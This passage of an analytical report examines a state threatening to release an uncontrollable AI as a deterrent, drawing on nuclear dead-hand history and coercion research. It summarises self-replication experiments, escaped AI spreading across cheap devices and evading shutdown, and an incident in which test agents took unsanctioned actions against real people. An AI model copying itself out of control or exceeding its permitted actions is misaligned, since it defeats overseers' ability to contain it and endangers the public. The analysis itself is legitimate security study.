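One Soviet proposal was similar to the president's broadcast. Podvig reports that officials discussed switching on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and warning the adversary that they had done so. The leadership never adopted the proposal. Podvig also doubts that explaining Soviet launch procedures to the Americans would have achieved much, since they had been very sceptical of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. When Blair described the system in the New York Times after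 the Cold War, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his account unlikely but not impossible. A mid-sized state with an untested AI should expect more doubt than a superpower with a tested system faced.

### Perimeter, Kahn's machine and an AI

Unlike Kahn's machine, which needed no human order and allowed no override, Perimeter needed two human decisions, one to switch it on and another to fire. It could launch only existing missiles that had survived an attack, so it added nothing to the damage the Soviet Union could do. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive an attack and could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners could estimate the size of the catastrophe, which would have been immense, but the president cannot give such an estimate for a released AI.

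Perimeter was also safest when it was not in use, whereas a holder that runs its AI every day for research or administration has to confine it every day, even outside a crisis. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. It is unknown whether they succeeded, but they could at least count the locks and codes between a missile and its launch. It is hard to see how the holder's engineers could show that a capable AI met such a standard.

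Korobushin also described a Soviet plan for crews to blow up their missiles, instead of firing them, if a conventional attack threatened to overrun the silos. He called this standard procedure and said they had mines and demolition charges ready. A president about to lose the computing centre could likewise erase the AI. This would keep the AI from the rival and protect the world from it, and the president could still surrender. The rival's analysts would surely notice this option, which would give them reason to doubt the president's threat to release the AI.

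### The American argument over a dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They worried that an attack might kill American leaders or cut off their communications before they could decide how to respond. A Soviet land-based missile took about half an hour to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning.

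They considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of attacking first on strong warning of an attack, or station missiles close to its enemies so that they too had little time to react and might agree to arms control. Each had drawbacks, so they raised a fourth possibility. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They admitted that AI had failed in many ways and that no one could train it on real nuclear wars. They mainly wanted the problem taken seriously, they said, whichever remedy the country chose.

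The proposed system would have been more automatic than Perimeter in that it would have judged an attack that was still on its way, when false alarms are possible. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was not new. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington from off the coast. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but it is slower over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time. American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate in any case. O'Brien also doubted that a computer could cope with the information it would get. An AI can master the board game Go partly because the positions of the pieces are never in dispute, whereas an enemy would feed a military computer false data before a war and destroy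 its sensors and communications once one began.

In *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who later ran the experiments on automated threats with Schwartz, added that people tend to trust automated systems, sometimes even when they have said they wouldn't. In one study, pilots said they would want confirmation before believing an automated engine-fire warning, but in the simulator they acted without it and afterwards remembered confirmation that had never existed. Keeping an officer in the loop therefore helps only if the officer is willing to judge that the system is wrong.

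The critics have largely prevailed in official policy. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American defence law for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi not to give AI authority over those decisions. Neither addresses a threat to release an AI without nuclear weapons.

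The holder cannot use the best American reply because it has no submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so its case for automation is stronger than America's. But the objection about bad information is also stronger, because a mid-sized state has fewer satellites and radars to tell an invasion from an exercise, and its rival could blind those it has.

### Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons early

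Pakistan has a smaller economy and weaker conventional forces than India, and it fears losing a war on its own territory. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a few weeks after India did. Unlike India, it has never promised not to use them first.

In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, told visiting Italian researchers that Pakistan might use it if India conquered a large part of the country, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. Kidwai did not say how much territory or how many aircraft. This vagueness makes salami tactics harder, because India cannot be sure which small step would trigger a nuclear response. A human leader can apply vague thresholds, but the president's automatic trigger would need exact ones.

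Indian officers later developed plans, often called Cold Start, for quick, shallow invasions meant to stop short of those lines. Pakistan answered in 2011 by testing the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended for nuclear use against troops on the battlefield. A threat to use one small weapon on an advancing column is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Delhi, since India would certainly destroy Pakistani cities in return for Delhi. But India has threatened massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, however small, so carrying out even the smaller threat could end in Pakistan's ruin. The president cannot make a similarly limited threat, because nobody could confine an uncontrollable AI to one battlefield.

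Short-range missiles are also hard to control. To be useful they have to be near the front, where Indian forces might overrun them or cut them off from headquarters. Pakistan says its National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, keeps control of every launch, but it has not said publicly whether commanders would get authority to fire in a war. The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in *Posturing for Peace?* (2010) that a threat of early use is hard to make credible without delegating some launch authority, and that doing so raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the same trade-off.

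There is no record of whether using nuclear weapons on the battlefield would work. In 2017 a RAND workshop discussed a scenario in which Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports this scenario as a prompt for discussion, so it is not evidence that India would give way. The paper reports another such prompt, in which a collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at its neighbours.

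### What happened at Kargil

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. Pakistan said the intruders were independent fighters. India discovered them in May and fought for two months to push them out. It used artillery and aircraft but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. At the end of May Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. On 4 July, under pressure from President Clinton, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif agreed to withdraw.

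Sumit Ganguly and S. Paul Kapur give opposite interpretations of the 1999 Kargil war in *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb* (2010). Ganguly thinks nuclear weapons kept the war small. In 1965, India responded to a Pakistani operation in Kashmir by sending its army across the international border towards Lahore. It did not do so after a similar provocation in 1999, and Ganguly thinks this was because Pakistan now had the bomb.

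Kapur thinks nuclear weapons helped to cause the war. In his view, they shielded Pakistan while it seized territory, much as Kahn had predicted for a state with a doomsday machine, and gave it reason to hope that frightened outsiders would intervene. Indian leaders told Kapur that they had not crossed the line mainly because they wanted to keep international support and expected to win without crossing it. They said they would have crossed it if necessary. Ganguly's side can reply that politicians have little reason to admit that an enemy's threat frightened them, and that Pakistani officers had reportedly considered such an operation before the tests.

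Both readings can be true, since a weapon can encourage its owner to start a small war and also discourage the enemy from turning it into a big one. Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have protected its homeland, but they fairly clearly did not let it keep the mountain posts at Kargil, because India fought for the posts anyway and Pakistan withdrew.

Later crises suggest that nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, even on a state's own territory. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory, and in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air bases with missiles. It did not invade in either case. A similar outcome is the more realistic prospect for the president. The AI might deter an army from marching on the capital but not an air raid, which could target the computing centre.

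### Do nuclear threats work?

Scholars who have studied the question statistically disagree too. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for self-defence but nearly useless for blackmail. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they analysed more than 200 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to compel others to do something, such as give up territory. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without a major fight, and their statistical models allowed for differences in conventional strength and in what was at stake. Nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and states without nuclear weapons about a third. In a 2017 book they added case studies of the main nuclear crises, and count Kargil as a failure.

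Their explanation, as Schwartz and Horowitz quote it, is that "it is exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable". Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing land, and using them would do the attacker enormous political and economic harm even if the victim could not retaliate.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same issue. He looked only at the 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into pairs of opponents and recorded each side's outcome separately, which gave 52 cases. The side with more warheads achieved its aims just over half the time, and the side with fewer about 15% of the time. Kroenig argues that a state with the larger arsenal is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war because it would suffer less in one.

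The disagreement comes largely from what each study counts. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that a state may win a crisis through diplomacy or conventional force rather than through a threat. Kroenig objects that most of the threats in their data have little to do with a nuclear confrontation. His own 52 cases include each pair of opponents twice, so fewer than 52 are independent. Neither dataset can include a threat so effective that the other side never started a crisis.

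Neither side's argument helps the president much. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, an AI threat would be a poor way to win back a lost province. Kroenig's argument allows that nuclear threats work beyond self-defence, but only for the state that would suffer less if they were carried out. A released AI might harm the holder at least as much as the rival, in which case the holder would not have that advantage.

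Defence against invasion is the holder's strongest case because both sides of the debate broadly accept it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that even the sceptics make an exception for direct self-defence against an attack that threatens a state's existence. The defender has more at stake, which makes its threat easier to believe, and the attacker can back down by not moving. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the appeal of such a threat in 1950, ten years before Kahn's book. Thompson retells his example, in which Moscow, on the brink of defeat, halts an invasion by threatening to set off hydrogen bombs that would cover the world in radioactive dust.

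A defender may not need to be very convincing, either. Geist and Lohn quote the British defence minister Denis Healey, who reckoned that "only five per cent credibility of American retaliation" was enough to deter the Russians, though reassuring the Europeans took ninety-five per cent. His estimate of what deterrence required was a politician's impression, but it agrees with the arithmetic of critical risk.

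Nuclear weapons do not deter every incursion. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent troops into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal in the world and did not use it. The example shows that a border crossing is a poor trigger for a doomsday threat, though not that a full invasion would be safe, because the Ukrainian force threatened neither Moscow nor the Russian state. The president promised to release the AI as soon as the rival's troops crossed the border, but a rival could make that promise look absurd by sending one brigade across and stopping.

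### Whether leaders lose control

Threats that rely on chance depend on the idea that leaders can lose control of a crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found remarkably little evidence that events moved out of control in 1914, the usual example. His *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* disputes the familiar account that mobilisation timetables forced Europe into a war nobody had chosen. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not want a general war, but after weeks of exhausting diplomacy he stopped trying to prevent one, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control" rather than a loss of it.

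Historians and political scientists still dispute his reading. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) revive it in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article, because so much nuclear theory rests on the outbreak of war in 1914. If leaders chose war that summer, 1914 is poor evidence that a nuclear crisis would produce war by accident, and a threat to let such a crisis develop should frighten an enemy less than Schelling supposed. One contributor, Joshua Rovner, suggests that such threats may neither win concessions nor cause escalation.

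Trachtenberg's objection, like Pauly and McDermott's, is weaker when the threat is to loosen control over an AI, because the AI could escape while every leader was calm and in full command of the army. Diplomatic history cannot show this risk, so the evidence has to come from what AI systems can do and how often confinement fails.

Trachtenberg's argument is also a moral one. He thought that talk of great impersonal forces comforts politicians who want to escape blame, and that expecting to be blamed is one of the things that makes leaders careful. A president who withdraws a few guards each night until the AI gets out can say that it escaped, rather than be remembered for ordering its release. Having that excuse might make a leader readier to carry this kind of threat too far.

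## Tests and technical studies: what a released AI could do

If the president carried out the threat, technicians might stop the AI within hours or days, the AI might do serious damage that people could eventually contain, or people might lose control of it permanently. These outcomes roughly match what Stix and colleagues described as deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

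On the evidence available in December 2026, a president could truthfully promise the first outcome and make a reasonable case for a modest version of the second. No published test has shown an AI that could bring about the third. That may change within a few years, but a mid-sized state would still have trouble obtaining an AI that its rival did not already understand.

### What the damage would cost

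Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on future AI and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of it. Only 12 described the result precisely enough to estimate its cost. Eight of those described bounded loss of control, and the other four ended in human extinction. They set the lower limit for bounded loss of control at a cost of $1.4 billion, adapting the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national importance.

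Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of several scenarios by comparing them with past disasters. In one, an AI meant to protect American computer networks locks out the people who run them, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. For this scenario, they scaled up the regional damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States and averaged the two figures to get $13.3 trillion.

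The table below applies the critical-risk formula to some of these costs. For illustration, it assumes that the rival values a successful invasion at $200 billion and would bear the whole cost of the disaster. One row covers a real case, the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and, by Dubber and Lazar's estimate, caused more than $14 billion in damage.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Critical risk |
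|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself and steals from banks | $3 billion | 99% |
| The two worms of 2017 | $14 billion | 93% |
| Three months of power shortages in America and Europe | $2.26 trillion | 8% |
| Hospitals and ports across America slow to a crawl | $13.3 trillion | 1.5% |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 0.04% |

A rival that expected damage like that from the 2017 worms would invade even if it thought the disaster was 90% likely. If it expected other countries to bear nine-tenths of the cost, the power shortages would deter it only if it put the risk above 47%. The figure for extinction is barely meaningful because it averages the world's total wealth with an estimate that values each human life at $50,000, and a government thinking about the deaths of its own people would hardly reason that way.

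Stix and colleagues took the scenarios from other people's writing and did not estimate how likely they are. In one, which has nothing to do with escape, an email assistant gradually makes Americans more anxious about writing to each other, which costs $6.3 billion a year in medical bills. The two infrastructure scenarios begin with AI that people were already using in power grids and network security, whereas the president's AI would start outside the rival's power stations and have to find a way in.

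Two other scenarios are closer to the president's threat because the AI copies itself onto outside computers. In one, it steals about $3 billion, and in the other, it helps terrorists start a pandemic that costs $14.4 trillion.

Stix and colleagues use cost to measure both harm and persistence, so their scale has no place for an AI that is nearly impossible to remove but does little damage. Releasing such an AI may be the threat the holder could make most honestly in the next few years.

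### What AI systems can do unaided

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62. The rival's analysts could therefore be more confident about how fast AI is improving than about what it can do today.

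These horizons come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. An escaped AI would also have no automatic score to rely on, and would have to judge for itself whether an opportunity was real or a trap.

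AI companies' internal records also show weaker performance than the benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those agents were working for people who wanted them to succeed, whereas a released AI would face people trying to shut it down.

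The length of cyber task that leading AI models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up, according to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from release in April 2026, could find more than ten thousand software flaws in networks that people had believed to be highly secure. Finding flaws falls far short of keeping a country's power off for three months, but an AI with this skill could adapt its attacks, which the worms of 2017 could not do.

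### Copying itself

Stopping an AI that can't copy itself is only as hard as shutting down the computer it runs on. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that several skills needed for self-replication were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

Later experiments produced higher scores, also under conditions that favored the AI. In May 2026 the research group Palisade got AI agents to copy themselves in 81% of attempts, according to the technology site Live in the Future. Palisade had told the agents to replicate, and nobody reviewed their commands. The target machines ran software with a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed.

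In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic on whether an AI could spread across cheap household devices. In the main trial, described in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers put an AI program on one of eight simulated devices and told it to set up working copies on the others. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five attempts. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run the files published by its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

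Gregory Kurtzer, the head of a software company, said on X that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the testing software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The first two points matter much less for a deliberate release, because the president's engineers would also start the AI and tell it to spread. The missing passwords are still a serious weakness in the evidence.

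An AI that spread on its engineers' instructions could be uncontrollable without having aims of its own, if it had no way to receive new orders. The damage would then depend largely on those instructions, so the president could describe the consequences a little more confidently. But the rival might see such a release as an ordinary cyberattack with a badly controlled weapon, and plan for it as one.

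### Large and easy to find, or small and weak

Nolan reports that some leading models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained AI. Models that large must run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. Models with a few billion parameters can run on much cheaper equipment, and once copies had spread, nobody could switch them all off from one place.

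Anthropic's researchers got a model with 26 billion parameters to run, slowly, on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. At the same ratio, a single copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model would need nearly 3,000 boxes, and passing data among so many would slow it down further. The models that could do the most harm are therefore easier to switch off than smaller, much less capable ones. The holder could release a large model into data centres abroad, but their owners would have a strong incentive to notice that someone was using their most expensive machines.

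Small models would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double. If it doubled every three days, the AI would take two months to spread from one device to a million, and a month even if it started on a thousand. The rival's army might reach the capital before then. Slow growth would also give defenders time to study the AI while it was still rare.

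This trade-off is becoming less severe as small models acquire skills that only large ones used to have. If a small model in 2028 could find software flaws as well as Mythos Preview did in 2026, the holder could threaten serious damage that would be very hard to stop. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and Freeman forecast replication, not the damage a replicating AI could do.

Copies may also help one another. In the Anthropic tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a working copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A spreading AI could get better at surviving without any change to the model.

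### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argued against military cyber agents in June 2025, before most of these tests. They wrote that specialised AI tools could already carry out every stage of a cyberattack with little or no human help, except the last, in which the attacker decides how and when to complete the mission. They regarded joining the tools into one reliable agent as an engineering problem. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent, but they expected governments to rush agents into service before fully testing them, for fear of falling behind.

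Their argument depends on assumptions about computing power, persistence and defence, and the one about computing power is the weakest. They accept that an AI running across many distant machines would be slow and hampered by unreliable connections, but they expect well-funded states to overcome these problems within a few years. The experiment with television boxes supports them for small models, but it gives no reason to think that the largest models, which have the most worrying cyber skills, could run the same way.

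On persistence, they argue that defenders would have to find every fragment of the agent and, with billions of vulnerable devices online, could never be sure they had finished. They also argue that moving such large files need not give the agent away, since hackers have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large organisations without prompt detection. This is a good argument for an agent that stays hidden, but one that blacked out a country would alert network operators worldwide, who would all start looking for it.

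As a defence, Dubber and Lazar recommend separating critical networks from one another and keeping manual controls for water and electricity, though they note that operators often neglect such measures to save money. The harm from a release would therefore depend partly on how well the rival had prepared, which the rival knows better than the president does. A government whose power stations can run by hand could reasonably estimate h, the chance that a release would be catastrophic, to be well below the president's estimate.

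Dubber and Lazar also consider the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision. They answer that computers exchange data in standard, labelled formats, so an agent online has less to misinterpret than a robot on a battlefield. They argue that if simple worms could do $14 billion of damage, a system that can adjust its attacks should do more. A doomsday threat would have to do far more. The scenario in which American hospitals and ports slow drastically costs nearly a thousand times as much as both worms together.

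### Which AI a weaker state could get

The president could not release a rented leading model, because its files stay on the developer's computers. The developer can also cut off access. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the American Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals using its two newest leading models.

Building a rival to those models would take a very large number of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. They compare AI chips to uranium, and say that nations share an interest in keeping them away from terrorists and "small pariah states". Other nations would probably try to cut off a government's chip supply as soon as it threatened to release an uncontrollable AI. The chips it already owned might be enough to run a capable model, but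 not to train one that kept up with the leading models.

Downloading an open-weight model is much easier. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* judged in November 2025 that such models were not far behind the industry's best, and the gap is still months rather than years. Any government with the hardware can run GLM-5.2, the model that spread to all eight machines in Anthropic's test.

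An AI model that anyone can download is a poor basis for a doomsday threat. The rival's engineers could study how it behaves and prepare for it, and criminals or other governments could release it too. If the model has been public for a year without disaster, the president will struggle to persuade anyone that releasing one more copy would cause a catastrophe.

The holder could retrain an open-weight model to make it more dangerous, and the rival would not have the altered version to study. But the holder's engineers could not safely check whether they had succeeded. A stolen leading model would be more frightening, but it would still need a data centre, and the company that built it could use its own copy to help the rival prepare.

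### The rival's stronger AI

A much stronger neighbour would probably have better models than the holder and far more computers to run them on. An AI that can find ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure networks is also useful to the people who have to repair them. If the neighbour's models were several months ahead, its engineers could fix many flaws before the holder's AI found them.

Repairs help only where someone installs them. The rival could protect its own power grid and banks while millions of old household devices, and the networks of poorer countries, stayed open to the AI. Defenders would also have to find every copy to eliminate it. Stronger AI would therefore be better at limiting the damage than at removing the released system. Limiting the damage would be enough to weaken the president's threat, because the rival has little to fear from an AI that survives on a few thousand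 television boxes and does nothing important.

To escape human control permanently, a released AI would probably have to improve itself enough to overtake its pursuers' AI. There are signs that AI can speed up AI research. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November 2026 suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

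Those models ran in large data centres and worked with human experts. A released AI would have only the computing power it could take, while its pursuers kept improving their own systems. It could hardly improve faster than those systems unless governments reacted very slowly or their own AI proved unreliable. A mid-sized state that released an AI weaker than its rival's would therefore be much more likely to cause limited damage than a permanent loss of control.

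### No way to call it back

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises doubt that sanctions, lawsuits or even military force would deter a rogue AI once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

Whether a released AI could be deterred probably depends on how sophisticated it is. A simple self-copying program doesn't understand threats, but defenders can delete it wherever they find it. A more sophisticated AI that sought to preserve itself might respond to a threat to shut down the computers it needed. Bargaining with it would still be very difficult, because it would have no capital city to threaten, an agreement with one copy might not bind the others, and nobody could easily check whether it was keeping the agreement.

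Since the holder could not recall the AI, its rival would gain nothing by withdrawing troops after the release. The holder would therefore lose its only means of pressure when it most needed to bargain.

The holder would keep one thing of value, its engineers' knowledge of the AI. The president might offer the rival their help, including the original files, the training records and a list of known weaknesses, in exchange for a ceasefire. The offer would be worth less than a recall because nobody could guarantee that the help would work. The knowledge would also go out of date if later copies learned from the notes of earlier ones. And the rival might prefer to capture the engineers, which would give its army another reason to keep advancing.

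### What the rival cannot rule out

Suppose nine out of ten of the rival's experts think a release would be harmless, and the tenth thinks it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival's leaders give all ten equal weight, h is 5%. If they also think there is a 50% chance that the president would release the AI after an attack, they would put the risk of catastrophe from attacking at 2.5%. That is two and a half times the critical risk in the earlier base example, so one worried expert in ten is enough to deter the invasion.

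The same expert could also undo the deterrence. An AI that dangerous may cause a catastrophe even if the army stays at home. If the rival puts the chance of this at 2%, the critical risk rises to about 3%, and the president's 2.5% is no longer enough to deter the rival.

Real incidents will also affect how confident experts are that an escaped AI can be stopped. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a security test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI ran the test and could stop it, but a president who meant to carry out the threat would try to make sure that nobody could stop the AI. Incidents like this one can therefore make experts too confident that someone will always stop an escaped AI.

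The evidence goes out of date quickly. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so reassuring test results from last winter are weak evidence about the AI the holder might have this winter. The president's threat could become more frightening even if the president does nothing. But a rival that expects the AI to be far more dangerous next year also has a reason to attack this year.

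## Accident records: the chance of release without an attack

The president promises the rival that the AI will stay confined as long as the rival's army stays at home. An accidental release, one that happens when nobody has crossed the stated line, would break that promise and might cause the catastrophe without a war. Nobody knows how often this would happen. The closest records are of false alarms in nuclear warning systems and of recent incidents in which AI models under test gained access to computers that their developers thought the models couldn't reach.

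### Routes to an accidental release

The table lists six routes to accidental release, with a precaution against each. Every precaution makes a deliberate release slower or easier to prevent.

| Route | What happens | Precaution | What it costs the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | Officers or sensors mistake an exercise for an invasion | Wait for confirmation | The rival may bomb the computing centre during the wait |
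| Faulty trigger | A power cut or software error connects the AI | Require several separate signals | The rival can prevent release by blocking one signal |
| Theft or hacking | Outsiders copy the AI or take over the trigger | Keep a single copy offline | One air raid can destroy it |
| Unauthorised insider | An engineer releases the AI without orders | Require several people to agree | The rival needs to kill or bribe only one of them |
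| Probing by the rival | Hackers looking for the trigger's weaknesses set it off | Ignore small intrusions | The rival can proceed in small steps |
| Action by the AI | The AI finds a way out that its keepers missed | Keep network equipment out of the building | Engineers may need days to connect it |

If engineers only had to contain the AI, they could take every precaution in the third column. But to be able to release it before the bombs fall, the president needs a cable in the building and someone ready to plug it in.

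Kahn saw a similar conflict in nuclear forces. In his Daedalus essay, he wrote that a flock of geese on a radar screen was very unlikely to start a war unless one side was careless enough to install a fast-reacting system that nobody could recall. A commander who received an ambiguous warning could take a temporary step, such as sending bombers up, and wait for confirmation. But Kahn warned that such steps remove some of the usual safeguards, and that the enemy might misread them and go on alert too, which would seem to confirm the original warning.

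The president has few reversible steps available. Engineers can go to their posts and lay out the cables, but once they connect the AI, nobody can recall it the way a commander can recall a bomber. If the rival sees the engineers arriving, it may mistake the preparations for the release.

Insiders are probably more dangerous with an uncontrollable AI than they were with bombers. Kahn discussed the novel *Red Alert*, in which an incurably ill American general gets around elaborate safeguards to attack the Soviet Union. He thought an attack by a single deranged pilot was very unlikely to start a war. But one engineer with a copy of the AI's files and access to enough computers might be able to release it alone.

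Schwartz and Horowitz note that a hostile government or group might hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes before prices recovered. A person watching the president's trigger might have as little time to intervene, and the damage might be permanent.

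### What the holder can afford

The threat is worth making only if it prevents more harm than its accidents cause. Suppose that without it there is a 5% chance each year that the rival attacks and wins, and that defeat costs the holder 200. The expected loss is 10 a year. Now suppose the threat cuts the yearly chance of attack to 1%, and that an attack leads to catastrophe 10% of the time, as in the earlier base example. If a catastrophe costs the holder 1,000, its expected yearly loss is

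1% × (90% × 200 + 10% × 1,000) = 2.8.

The threat reduces the holder's expected loss by 7.2 a year, not counting accidents. An accidental catastrophe would also mean a loss of 1,000, so the threat benefits the holder only if the yearly chance of one is below about 0.72%. At that rate, the chance of at least one accidental catastrophe in ten years is about 7%.

If one in five releases is catastrophic, as in the base example, the holder can tolerate a 3.6% yearly chance of accidental release, or about one release every 28 years.

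| Case | Yearly loss without the threat | Yearly loss with it, before accidents | Highest tolerable yearly chance of accidental catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base figures | 10 | 2.8 | 0.72% |
| The threat cuts the chance of attack only to 3% | 10 | 8.4 | 0.16% |
| Invasion looms, and the threat cuts its chance from 50% to 10% | 100 | 28 | 7.2% |
| Defeat would cost the ruler 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 4% |
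| Catastrophe costs 10,000 | 10 | 11.8 | None |

In the last row, the threat is not worth making even if the AI never escapes by accident, because the small chance of having to carry it out outweighs the benefit of the wars it prevents. In the ruler's row, a ruler who would be executed after a defeat can tolerate more than five times the accident risk in the base case, which shows how a government might accept risks that its people would not.

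Kahn would have thought even the base figure too high. He put accidents at the top of his list of ways a nuclear war might start, mainly because he thought the others even less likely. He said nobody could realistically estimate the chance of accidental war, but it would be hard to convince him that it was above 1 in 10 a year. He wrote that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory because the situation could not be allowed to continue indefinitely. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 adds up to about 40% over fifty years.

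### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating such an attack, and the system sent the false data widely through the nuclear command network. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command plane took off, according to Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association. Staff at the warning centre checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Some officials had doubted the warning from the beginning because tensions with the Soviet Union were low.

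Three more malfunctions followed within months. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent circuit in a NORAD computer wore out and produced another false attack warning, which lasted about half an hour. Engineers changed the computer program to recognise the error, but when it recurred three days later, the program did not immediately do so. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, noted that the data were almost identical to those of 3 June. Officers contained the alarm at a lower level this time, but some bomber crews still started their engines.

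The sources disagree about which alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says it was the one in 1979, and that he was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Kimball says the call that woke him came at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

Outsiders examined these failures. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the June alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and Hart visited the Pentagon and NORAD. A holder of an uncontrollable AI might hide its near misses, because admitting them would weaken its promise to keep the AI confined. The people maintaining the release trigger would then have fewer failures to learn from.

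In a once-secret memo quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might mislead "from time to time", but that there was no chance anyone would take an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. An automatic trigger connected to a warning system would take such an action.

On 26 September 1983, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount, a Soviet warning system falsely showed an American missile strike. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report it as an attack.

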